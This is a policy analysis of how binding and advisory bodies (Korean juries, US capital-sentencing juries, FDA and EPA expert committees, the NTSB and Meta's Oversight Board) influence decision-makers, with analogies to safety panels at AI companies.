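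A Korean court may reject the jury's verdict, but it must then explain why to the defendant in open court and in the written judgment. A Korean judge who agrees with the jury doesn't have to give this explanation, whereas an American judge has to make findings either way. The Korean rule therefore makes overriding the jury more burdensome relative to agreeing with it. The explanation also lets the public and the appeals court see exactly where the judge and jury differed.

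In March 2010, the Supreme Court of Korea gave some jury acquittals more weight on appeal. Prosecutors there can appeal an acquittal, and an appeals court had convicted a defendant whom the trial court had acquitted in line with a unanimous jury. The Supreme Court ruled that when jurors have watched the witnesses testify and unanimously acquit, and the trial judge agrees with and adopts their verdict, an appeals court should respect their view of the evidence unless new evidence clearly and convincingly contradicts it.

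The ruling leaves the trial judge free to convict after the jury unanimously votes to acquit. But it gives a judge who dislikes reversals a reason to follow the jury, because an acquittal that agrees with the jury's verdict is harder to reverse than one she reaches alone. This incentive applies only to acquittals, which are the verdicts Korean judges most often reject.

The courts held 64 of these trials in 2008 and 274 in 2012. The judgment matched the jury's verdict in slightly under 90% of trials in 2008 and in about 92% of the 848 trials from 2008 to 2012. Kim, Park and colleagues (2013), in *Judge–Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found a rate of about 91% for the first three years. The cumulative rate later rose to about 93%. The increase is small, and the mix of cases also changed because a 2012 reform opened the procedure to many less serious charges.

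In about nine out of ten disagreements, the jury voted to acquit and the judge convicted. An overall agreement rate can therefore mislead a defendant about how likely a jury's acquittal is to stand. Suppose juries acquit in 15 trials out of 100, and the judge convicts in 7 of those but agrees with every other verdict. The agreement rate is 93%, yet the judge has overridden nearly half of the juries' acquittals. To show this, researchers need to report agreement rates for acquittals and convictions separately.

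### Capital sentencing in Florida and Alabama

American judges have overridden juries in death penalty cases, where the consequences are much greater. In Florida and Alabama, a jury first decided whether the defendant was guilty of murder, and that verdict was binding. The jurors then heard more evidence and recommended death or life imprisonment, but the judge could impose the other sentence.

Florida adopted this arrangement in 1972, and its Supreme Court soon limited it. In *Tedder v. State* (1975), the court required judges to give a jury's recommendation "great weight". A judge could impose death after a recommendation of life only if the facts supporting death were so clear and convincing that virtually no reasonable person could differ. Although the recommendation was formally advisory, this test was close to the one for setting aside a binding civil verdict.

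Florida judges overrode such recommendations anyway. In his dissent in *Harris v. Alabama* (1995), Justice John Paul Stevens counted 134 cases from 1972 to early 1992 in which they had imposed death after the jury recommended life, and 51 in which they had imposed life after the jury recommended death. The Florida Supreme Court reviewed every death sentence and reversed most of those imposed by override. No Florida judge overrode a jury to impose death after 1999.

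Alabama required much less deference. Under its 1981 law, the judge had to consider the jury's recommendation, but no rule fixed how much weight to give it. In *Harris*, the US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the Constitution did not require Alabama to adopt Florida's standard. From 2001, Alabama's own Supreme Court required judges to give specific reasons for an override, and from 2002 it told them to treat a recommendation of a life sentence as a factor in the defendant's favour, with more weight the more jurors supported it.

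In *Woodward v. Alabama*, a judge sentenced a man to death after the jury voted eight to four for life. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2013, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented. Her dissent compares the states by the number of times judges replaced a jury's recommendation of life with a death sentence.

| Period | Florida | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 89 | 30 |
| 1990s | 26 | 44 |
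| 2000 to 2013 | 0 | 26 |

Overrides disappeared in the state whose appeals court regularly reversed them and continued in the state with the weaker standard. This is better evidence that rules matter than an agreement rate would be, because judges in both states could lawfully override and heard the same evidence as their juries. But the counts do not show how many life recommendations the judges received in each period, and fewer recommendations would have meant fewer opportunities to override. Florida's *Tedder* rule also dates from 1975, before the 89 overrides of the 1980s, so its wording alone did not stop judges. They may have needed to see enough reversals to conclude that an override would probably fail.

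Defenders of override usually argued that judges see many murder cases and can correct a jury that reacts emotionally to one. If juries made mistakes in both directions equally often, judges should have corrected both kinds. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity based in Alabama, counted 112 overrides in the state, and 91% of them replaced life with death. Part of this imbalance could come from the voting rules. An Alabama jury needed ten votes out of twelve to recommend death but only seven to recommend life, so a death recommendation already required more jurors to agree. Florida juries could recommend death by a simple majority, but by Stevens's figures 72% of overrides there still replaced life with death.

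Elections are another possible explanation. Alabama chooses its trial judges in partisan elections, and Sotomayor argued that these judges appeared to have given in to electoral pressure. She pointed to a judge who had overridden juries to impose death six times and whose campaign advertisements named defendants he had sentenced to death. In *The Death Penalty in Alabama: Judge Override* (2011), the Equal Justice Initiative reported that overrides produced 30% of the state's new death sentences in 2008, an election year, compared with 7% in 1997, a non-election year. A comparison of two years is weak evidence, especially because a few cases can change the state's percentage a great deal.

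Evidence from Delaware, where the governor appoints judges with the state senate's consent, suggests that elections are not the whole explanation. Hans, Blume and colleagues (2015), in *The Death Penalty: Should the Judge or the Jury Decide Who Dies?*, studied thirty years of capital sentencing there, during which the state moved the final decision from juries to judges. Controlling for the features of each case, they found that the move significantly increased death sentences. Judges may be harsher than jurors for reasons unrelated to campaigning, such as long experience of violent crime, and elections could add to that difference.

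The US Supreme Court ended Florida's system in *Hurst v. Florida* (2016). The jurors had recommended death by seven votes to five, without recording which facts they had found, and the judge then made her own findings and imposed the sentence. The Court overturned the sentence by eight votes to one. It held that the Sixth Amendment requires a jury to find every fact needed for a death sentence, and that "a jury's mere recommendation is not enough". The sentence was invalid even though the judge had followed the jury's recommendation, because Florida law left the decisive findings to her.

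Florida then barred its judges from imposing death when the jury recommends life. In April 2017 Alabama, the last state to allow such overrides, abolished them too, but only for future cases. People whom judges had already sentenced to death against their juries' advice remained on death row.

### How the rules differ

The table compares the arrangements, with Florida and Alabama as they stood before these reforms.

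| | US federal civil cases | South Korea | Florida | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference the trial judge owes | None | None | Great weight, with a very high bar for overriding life | Consideration, with somewhat more weight from 2002 |
| Reasons | The judge's own findings in every case | An explanation for each departure | Written findings for a death sentence | Written findings, and specific reasons for an override from 2001 |
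| Effect of the verdict on appeal | None | Extra protection for a unanimous acquittal that the judge adopted | Close review of overrides to death | Little |
| How judges keep their posts | Appointment for life | Renewable ten-year terms | Non-partisan elections | Partisan elections |

A federal judge has the fewest external reasons to follow an advisory jury. She cannot lose her post for an unpopular decision, she writes findings whether or not she follows the jury, and the appeals court doesn't consider what the jury thought. If she defers, she probably does so out of respect for the jurors or concern for how the public will see the outcome. Those reasons are strong in a case as prominent as Musk's but may be weak in one that no newspaper covers.

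Florida made its appeals court enforce the jury's advice, so a judge who expected to be reversed had little to gain from an override, because the sentence probably wouldn't last. In Alabama, a judge could expect an override to survive more often, and may also have expected voters to approve of it. Publicity helps an advisory panel only if the audience agrees with the panel. Voters who favour the death penalty could reward a judge for overriding a jury's recommendation of a life sentence, just as investors could reward a chief executive for releasing a product that her safety panel wanted to delay.

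### Deference or shared evidence

An agreement rate combines two things, how often the judge would have disagreed with the jury if she had sat alone, and how often she then gives way. If d is the share of cases in which she would have disagreed, and g is the share of those in which she follows the jury anyway, then

agreement rate = 1 − d × (1 − g)

Korea's rate of 92% for 2008 to 2012 fits many combinations.

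| Cases in which the judge would have disagreed (d) | Share of those in which she gave way (g) |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0% |
| 12% | 33% |
| 16% | 50% |
| 22% | 64% |

In the first row the judges never defer, and in the last they defer in most disagreements. Choosing between the rows requires an estimate of d from a setting where judges cannot defer.

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 American criminal trials how they would have decided the case without a jury. The judges' answers had no effect on the outcome. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials, counting each hung jury as half an acquittal and half a conviction. In 19% the judge would have convicted where the jury acquitted, and in 3% the judge would have acquitted where the jury convicted.

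Hearing the same evidence was therefore enough for judges and juries to agree in nearly four-fifths of cases, without any deference. They also disagreed in the same direction as in Korea, so the Korean pattern probably reflects a general difference between judges and lay jurors. If Korean judges would have disagreed with juries as often as the American judges did, the last row of the table applies, and the Korean judges deferred to the jury in almost two-thirds of disagreements.

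That is probably too high, because the Korean figures include trials in which the defendant admitted the main facts, leaving little to disagree about. If such trials were 30% of the total and produced no disagreement, and judges would have disagreed with juries in 22% of the rest, d would fall to about 15% and judges would have deferred in roughly half of the disagreements. The judges' opinions can also persuade a divided jury before it votes, which lowers d further. Some deference by Korean judges is plausible on these figures, but its size depends on assumptions that cannot be tested using the agreement rate.

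Courts could directly measure an advisory jury's influence on the judge by having each judge write down her own conclusion and seal it before the jury returns. A researcher could then count how often the final judgment followed the jury's verdict over the judge's first opinion. Companies could do the same with a safety panel if the chief executive recorded her intended decision before reading the panel's report.

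## How often the US drug regulator departs from its expert committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, usually knows more about a new medicine than the outside scientists on its advisory committees. It holds the full clinical trial data and can question the manufacturer for months, while the committees get briefing papers and a day of presentations. A judge and an advisory jury, by contrast, sit through the same trial. Researchers have compared hundreds of the committees' votes with the FDA's later decisions.

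### How a committee reaches its vote

According to the FDA, the director of the division reviewing a drug usually decides whether to consult a committee. A committee ordinarily has nine standing members, most of them physicians and scientists, who serve for up to four years. The agency adds temporary members for particular meetings. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues found that temporary members made up half of the participants at 88 meetings (*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, 2024).

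Members normally read one briefing document from FDA staff and another from the company. At the meeting, both sides present their evidence and members of the public can speak. The committee then spends about three hours on questions, discussion and voting, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modelled the process using meeting transcripts and estimated that deliberation makes the committees' decisions significantly more accurate.

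The FDA writes the questions, and committee members answer yes or no, sometimes with a third option such as "uncertain". The agency's officials then make the decision. They can ask the company for more studies first, but the committee has to answer on the day of the meeting.

### Agreement from 2010 to 2021

For *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) collected the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. They compared the majority vote on each proposed approval, safety measure or withdrawal with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022. After they excluded ties, votes that a second meeting had replaced, and actions they could not classify, 298 votes remained. The FDA's action matched 262 of them, or 88%.

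Of the 298 votes, 207 concerned the first approval of a new drug.

| Committee's vote | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 142 | 5 | 97% |
| Against approval | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The approval rate was 63 percentage points higher after a positive vote than after a negative one. This gap doesn't measure how much a positive vote improves a drug's chances, because committees tend to vote for drugs with good trial results, and the FDA would probably approve most of those drugs without a committee vote.

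Committees with no influence could produce the same table. Suppose FDA officials had privately decided all 207 cases before the meetings, 162 for approval and 45 against, and never changed their minds. If committee members read the same trials and reached the officials' conclusion about 88% of the time, they would vote for 142 of the 162 drugs and against 40 of the 45, as in the table. The table would also look the same if the officials had no opinion of their own and followed the committee in all but 25 cases.

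Daval and colleagues mention both possibilities and add a third, that the FDA may organise a meeting to favour the decision it already wants. It could do this because it controls the questions and the choice of temporary members. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the temporary members' recommendation matched the FDA's later decision at 88% of meetings, against 81% for the permanent members. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the agency picks people who will agree with it.

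The FDA's choice of which drugs to refer to committees can also raise the agreement rate. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues warn in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (2026) that the observed agreement may partly reflect selective use of committees. If officials don't call a meeting when they expect unwelcome advice, the most likely disagreements never come to a vote. This concern has grown because the FDA now refers far fewer new drugs to committees than it did in 2010.

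### Why an earlier study found a stricter agency

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied 376 committee votes on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015 for the *Milbank Quarterly*. The FDA went against 22% of them, and in three-quarters of those disagreements it was stricter than its advisers. In Daval and colleagues' figures for first approvals, the FDA was more lenient than its advisers in 20 of 25 disagreements.

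Most of this conflict comes from how long the researchers waited before classifying a decision. Zhang and colleagues allowed one year. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that 48 of their 62 stricter decisions were refusals of new products, 29 of which later won approval. Daval and colleagues also recorded each new drug's status after one year, and their data give both results.

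| First approvals, 2010 to 2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, no approval | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Negative vote, approval | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |
| Share of disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 73% | 20% |

The totals differ slightly because the later column leaves out eight votes that a second meeting replaced. The FDA can still approve an unapproved drug in a later year, but it rarely withdraws an approval. So over time, more positive votes count as agreements and more negative votes count as disagreements, and the overall rate hardly changes.

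One year after the vote, the FDA had agreed with 85% of positive votes and 88% of negative ones, rates that give no sign of a leaning toward approval. This weakens the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter's conclusion that the agency "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs", reported by Craven (2023) in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*. Kanter was comparing later figures, which showed 97% agreement with positive votes and 67% with negative ones.

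Many of the late approvals were probably not overrides either. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. In 700 days a company can run another trial, and approving a drug because of new results does not override a vote taken before they existed. The FDA seldom asked a committee to vote again on a drug it had voted against, but all six of these second votes supported approval. The one-year figure of 8 approvals after 66 negative votes is therefore the better estimate of how often the FDA overrides advice to refuse a new drug.

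The FDA was the stricter side in three-quarters of disagreements, but it also had more chances to be, because committees made many more favourable recommendations than unfavourable ones. It rejected 23% of the favourable recommendations and 19% of the unfavourable ones, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). Almost half of the stricter decisions fell in 2008 and 2009, before Daval and colleagues' data begin in 2010, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. For 2017 to 2021, Chaudhry and colleagues again used a one-year limit and found that the FDA's action matched 85% of recommendations.

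### What predicted disagreement

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to go against a committee whose members were divided. In one later case, a committee voted 8 to 5 to delay a decision on the cancer drug selinexor until a larger trial finished. The FDA approved the drug in July 2019 anyway, relying partly on confidential early results from that trial.

Officials may find a narrow majority less persuasive and a decision against it easier to defend. But committees also tend to split when the evidence is ambiguous, and in those cases officials who ignored the vote would often disagree with the majority anyway. The link between divided votes and officials' disagreement with the committee is therefore no better proof of influence than the overall agreement rate.

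The FDA also disagreed with its committees more often about the safety of products already on sale, such as whether to add a warning or withdraw the product. It went against 13 of 27 such votes. In 12 of the 13, it had not taken a safety measure within a year of the committee's recommendation, so when it disagreed, it was usually more lenient than its advisers.

On both kinds of question, the FDA tended to leave things as they were. In 73 of the 83 disagreements, the committee wanted a new product, a new use or a new safety measure, and the FDA had not acted on the advice by the time the researchers classified its decision. Zhang told BioWorld (*FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but*, 2019) that the agency may avoid new actions to preserve its credibility. The pattern would look the same if the FDA were just slow to act. Daval and colleagues, who used a longer follow-up and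 studied a somewhat different period, found disagreement on only 3 of 26 safety votes.

Media coverage, committee members' conflicts of interest and statements by public speakers did not predict disagreement. Officials may still follow advice partly to avoid a scandal. Zhang and colleagues counted articles in three national newspapers during the six months before each meeting, which is a poor measure of the attention an override would attract afterwards. The meetings were also open to the public, so officials could rarely expect to override a committee unnoticed. A 2007 law had limited how many members could have conflicts of interest, which left fewer cases to compare.

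### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known override concerned aducanumab, a drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid plaques, the clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials after an independent committee found that they were unlikely to show a benefit. Biogen then analysed additional data, which suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline in one trial, Study 302, but not in the identically designed Study 301. The company decided to seek approval.

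FDA staff worked unusually closely with Biogen on aducanumab (Aduhelm). The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and the company in a year (*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, 2022). The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, which the agency had previously done only for cancer drugs on which there was broad consensus. The agency's statisticians had doubts about aducanumab, and the congressional investigators found that the document did not adequately represent the differing views within the FDA. An internal FDA review also concluded that a joint document had been inappropriate.

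The advisory committee met on 6 November 2020. The FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee (PCNS) Meeting* (2020) lists the draft questions. In one, the FDA asked members to judge Study 302 "independently and without regard for Study 301". In the last, it asked whether, in light of all the evidence, they could reasonably treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. Members also criticised the agency for bias in how it presented the analyses, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020).

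None of the questions concerned accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. It lets a company rely on a substitute measure, such as a change in a brain scan, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare* reports that the committee did not discuss this option because a senior FDA official indicated that the agency was not considering it.

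In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen it would consider accelerated approval instead, and it approved the drug on 7 June. The same day, Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision in a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He acknowledged that the conflicting trials left uncertainty about whether patients benefited, but argued that there was substantial evidence that the drug reduced plaque and that less plaque was reasonably likely to mean a benefit.

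The FDA approved the drug on the ground that plaque could stand in for a benefit to patients, a question it had never put to the committee. In doing so it overrode the members' general conclusion that the evidence was too weak, though Dunn's memo did not dispute their answer on Study 302. The members came closest to voting on the plaque question when they were asked whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease. Five said yes and six were uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

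Three committee members resigned over the approval of aducanumab. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent US history" (Walsh, Merrick and colleagues, 2021, *Aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease?*). Some of those who resigned said the process "made a mockery" of the committee's role, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. Kesselheim later co-authored Daval and colleagues' study.

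The approval did not bring aducanumab into wide use. Biogen initially set the price at $56,000 a year. European and Japanese regulators declined to approve the drug in December 2021, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, then decided to cover the drug only for patients enrolled in trials, and Biogen stopped marketing it in 2022, according to epocrates' *Biogen discontinues Alzheimer disease drug Aduhelm* (2024).

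In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Biogen said the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy, and AJMC (2024) reported that the company had failed to find a partner or outside financing. Because the trial ended early, it could not show whether the committee had been right. The committee's vote may have made Medicare and the foreign regulators more cautious, but they could also read the trial results themselves.

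### How to measure influence

Only one of the fifteen studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed set out to estimate the influence of committee votes. *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011) used approval data from 1997 to 2006 and found that the FDA was more likely to approve a product, and did so sooner, when a larger share of members voted for it. The study adjusted for other characteristics of the applications, but a drug with stronger evidence tends to win both more votes and easier approval. Unless the adjustments capture everything the experts could see in the trial data, the estimate will attribute some of the effect of the evidence to the vote.

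A better study would record the FDA's view before the committee votes, much as a judge could seal her own conclusion before the jury returns. The view recorded would have to be that of the person who will make the decision, because officials within the agency can disagree. The agency's statisticians doubted aducanumab, for example, while the head of its neuroscience office supported it. Gardner (2026) reports in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* that a committee backed Replimune's melanoma drug in July 2026, although the FDA had already refused it twice and the agency's scientists still had concerns. An approval after such a vote is better evidence of the committee's influence than approval of a drug that everyone at the agency already favoured. Even so, the senior officials who make the decision may have changed their minds before the meeting.

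Officials can also change their minds after a vote for unrelated reasons, such as new data from the company. To separate these reasons from the committee's influence, the FDA could record its first view of each application in a borderline group, then send a random half to a committee. If officials reversed themselves on 5% of the applications that no committee saw and 15% of those that went to one, consulting a committee would account for the extra 10 percentage points.

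Forrest and colleagues recommend methods that imitate this kind of randomisation using existing data. One such method would compare drugs that narrowly won a vote with drugs that narrowly lost. A drug that won 7 to 6 probably has much the same evidence as one that lost 6 to 7, so a large difference in their approval rates would suggest that the majority's verdict itself matters. There may be too few close votes for a reliable answer. The comparison would also miss any influence of the discussion or of lopsided votes, which officials may find hardest to defy.

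## The duty to answer advice in public

When the FDA approved aducanumab against its advisers' vote, the head of its neuroscience office wrote a memo explaining why. Many decision-makers can override a panel without saying anything. A duty to respond requires them to answer the panel's advice in public, which makes overriding the panel harder mainly because others can see it happen.

The duty's effect depends on its details. Without a deadline, a chief executive whose safety panel wants to delay a model can say she is still considering the advice until people lose interest. Even with a deadline, she could publish platitudes. A weak answer has consequences for her only if somebody can compare it with the panel's argument and act if it falls short. For example, a court might send the decision back, or the panel might publish a reply.

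### Clean air limits in the United States

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common air pollutants and to review them at least every five years. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of seven outside experts, recommends changes. An opinion of the D.C. Circuit (2002), the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these limits, explains how the EPA must respond. When the agency proposes a limit, it must summarise the committee's advice and, if the proposal "differs in any important respect" from that advice, explain why. It must do so before the limit becomes final, so the committee and the public can criticise the explanation while the EPA can still revise the proposal.

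In January 2006, the EPA proposed to keep the annual limit for fine particles, which come mostly from burning fuel, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The committee wanted 13 or 14. It cited studies from Phoenix, Santa Clara County in California and eight Canadian cities, which linked short-term exposure to ill health in places where the annual average was below 15. The EPA did not dispute these findings. It said studies of short-term exposure were more appropriate for setting the daily limit, and it left the annual limit at 15.

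Several states and environmental groups sued. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had not adequately explained why it rejected the committee's recommendation. The agency had stated a preference without showing why the studies were irrelevant to the annual limit, though it had treated such studies as relevant in 1997. The court refused to consider an argument that the EPA first made in its brief, because an agency must defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time. It also refused to consider a letter that the committee sent after the head of the EPA had signed the rule, so the committee had to object before the decision.

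The same judges rejected a second limit, meant to protect visibility. The committee had recommended a range of limits measured around midday, when humidity distorts the readings least. The EPA reused its health limit instead. It argued that this was stricter, because 27% of counties would fail it and only 24% would fail one of the limits in the committee's range. But the table with those figures also showed that 47% to 85% of counties would fail six other limits in that range. The judges quoted a letter in which the committee had already told the EPA that the similarity between the percentages was "a numerical coincidence". The judges are not scientists, so the committee's written objection made it much easier for them to see what was wrong with the EPA's reasons.

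On another question, the EPA disagreed with the committee and won in court. A risk assessment had predicted, on one set of assumptions, 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under the EPA's limits, and perhaps 80% fewer if the annual limit were 12. The committee and the EPA's own staff considered the assessment reliable. The EPA did not rely on it because the underlying studies could not show whether fine particles were harmless below some level. The judges accepted this because the agency had examined the data and listed its concerns. The EPA could therefore override the scientists if it answered them properly, even when many lives might be at stake.

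The court ruling did not immediately change the annual limit either, because the judges sent it back to the EPA but left it in force. Cancelling it would have removed the protection it did provide. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012, almost four years later and under a different president, so the ruling may not have been the only reason. Still, Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) pointed out that the views of independent advisers carry weight in court even after political leaders have overridden them.

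An override is easier to defend when it rests on policy. In 2008, the EPA set its main ozone limit at 75 parts per billion, though the committee had recommended 60 to 70. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). According to The Regulatory Review's *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* (2013), the judges could not tell whether the committee believed that lower levels were harmful or simply wanted more caution while the science was uncertain. They assumed it wanted more caution, and held that the EPA's policy judgment prevails over the committee's if the EPA gives a rational explanation. A panel can protect its advice by stating separately what the evidence shows and how much risk it would accept. If a safety panel reports only "do not release", a chief executive can easily say that she weighs the same risks differently.

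### A European court's standard for reasons

European Union law sets a more exact standard. Farmers added the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Some governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and that the resistance would spread to people. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The Council of member states' ministers still banned it throughout the EU that December.

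Pfizer was then the only company in the world that made the drug, according to *Precautionary Principle*, an article in the German Law Journal. Pfizer asked the EU courts to annul the ban. InforMEA's case summary, *Pfizer Animal Health SA v. Council of the European Union* (2002), lists the company's complaints, including errors in the risk assessment and misuse of the precautionary principle.

The Court of First Instance (2002), then the EU's second-highest court, ruled that an EU institution may depart from a scientific committee's opinion but must explain why its findings differ from the committee's. Its reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. It can base those reasons on a further opinion from the same committee, or on other evidence at least as strong as the original opinion.

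The Council met this standard by relying on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports from other expert bodies, so Pfizer lost. The judges checked that the Council had not acted arbitrarily, but did not decide how dangerous the drug was. They also left it to the political institutions to decide how much risk was acceptable, since the scientists had no democratic mandate. The American and European courts therefore agree that the decision-maker should make the value judgments, but the European courts require more of the decision-maker when the disagreement is about science.

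The rule also makes it harder to give adequate reasons, because officials need expert support before they can refuse expert advice. At an AI company, a similar rule would stop a chief executive from answering a technical objection with a paragraph about customer demand, but it would do less to stop her from hiring a second group of experts who already agreed with her. The Council had national and international reports to draw on, and a rich company could commission its own.

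### Ninety days to answer accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent more of them, but it can't order anyone to follow its advice. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and state whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of it. The Secretary must give detailed reasons for refusing any part of it.

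The Secretary of Transportation must also send a timetable for carrying out the recommendations he accepts. The Clean Air Act requires an explanation only when the EPA departs from advice, but a department can also defeat advice by agreeing with it and then doing nothing. For recommendations about airline operations, the Secretary must report to Congress every year on those he has refused or not finished carrying out, and explain any missed deadlines in his timetables. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) goes further than the statute by allowing only 30 days for urgent recommendations and requiring regular written updates on every open recommendation.

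The NTSB itself judges the Secretary's reasons and publishes the result. The statute doesn't call for a court to review them. PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from the agency that regulates hazardous cargo, lists the labels for open recommendations, which include "acceptable response", "acceptable alternate response" and "unacceptable response". Since 2024, the law has also required the NTSB to put every recommendation and reply in a free online database. Previously, it only had to make copies available at a reasonable cost.

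A public file can keep a recommendation active after a regulator has declined it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, to require charter airlines to adopt safety management systems, formal programmes for finding and reducing risks. Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that the FAA was offering a voluntary programme while it studied whether a mandate was feasible. In 2024 the FAA made the systems compulsory. The NTSB may not have caused that change, but it never had to start the argument over.

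The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. This rate depends on the board's own judgment of whether a recipient has done enough, and the board can accept an alternative to the action it recommended. The rate also depends on whether open recommendations are counted. If the board issues 100 recommendations, closes 60 as acceptable and 15 as unacceptable, and leaves 25 open, the acceptance rate is 80% of the closed recommendations but 60% of all of them.

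The figure is also weak evidence about the effect of the duty to respond. The NTSB sends recommendations to manufacturers, airlines and state governments as well as to the department, but the 90-day rule covers only the department. If companies with no duty to answer adopt recommendations about as often as the department does, the main reason for adoption is probably the NTSB's reputation or the quality of its investigations. Comparing the two groups would help separate these explanations, especially if researchers could match recommendations of similar cost.

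### Rulings and recommendations at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board issues both binding and advisory verdicts, which allows a comparison within one institution. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, while its policy recommendations only require Meta to answer publicly within sixty days. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, two of its members, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*).

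The number of binding decisions probably overstates how often the Oversight Board has forced Meta to do something. The board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of ruling, all binding. Standard decisions follow an in-depth review, and expedited decisions deal with urgent cases. Summary decisions cover cases in which Meta reversed its decision on the post after the board selected the case, so they order nothing new. These cases show that the board has influence before it rules, since selecting a case was apparently enough to make Meta look at the post again.

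Meta can also ask the board for a policy advisory opinion, which gives general advice without deciding a case. The company must answer this advice too, but no regulator or court routinely checks its answers. The board, researchers and journalists therefore have to find out whether Meta has done what it promised.

In 2024 Meta promised the board at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 the board announced that it had secured further funding through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The board did not disclose the amount. Multi-year funding makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for one unwelcome ruling, but the company still decides every few years whether to renew the funding.

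### What the acceptance figures count

Meta and the Oversight Board each publish figures that sound like acceptance rates for the board's recommendations. Meta's figures come from its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The board's come from its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* and from Yoshino and Lemos.

| Source | Recommendations | Share | What the share includes |
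|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, mid-2025 | 309 | 81% | Meta has committed to implementing them or exploring whether it can |
| Meta, end of 2025 | 326 | 80% | The same |
| Oversight Board, 2024 report | 317 | 74% | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does |
| Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026 | More than 300 | About 75% | Adopted in whole or in part, by the board's count |

Meta's share is the most generous because it includes recommendations whose feasibility the company is only exploring, which doesn't commit it to carrying them out. The other 20% is about 65 recommendations, including the outright refusals and probably some that Meta regards as existing work. Meta may also drop a recommendation after exploring it, so the number it never carries out could be higher than 65.

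The Oversight Board uses published information to verify whether Meta has fully or partly implemented a recommendation. But its 74% figure also includes unfinished work and work that Meta reports it already does, so it is a poor estimate of how many recommendations have changed anything.

Meta's half-yearly updates give a better idea of what happens after it accepts advice. According to the latest, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta has followed the board's guidance and now gives affected users more specific notices when it removes content that governments have formally reported. Over one year, the rate at which it notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

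In the appendix to that update, Meta classes 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term. It will give no further updates on the other two. The board often states in advance what would satisfy it, so readers can check Meta's account against that standard.

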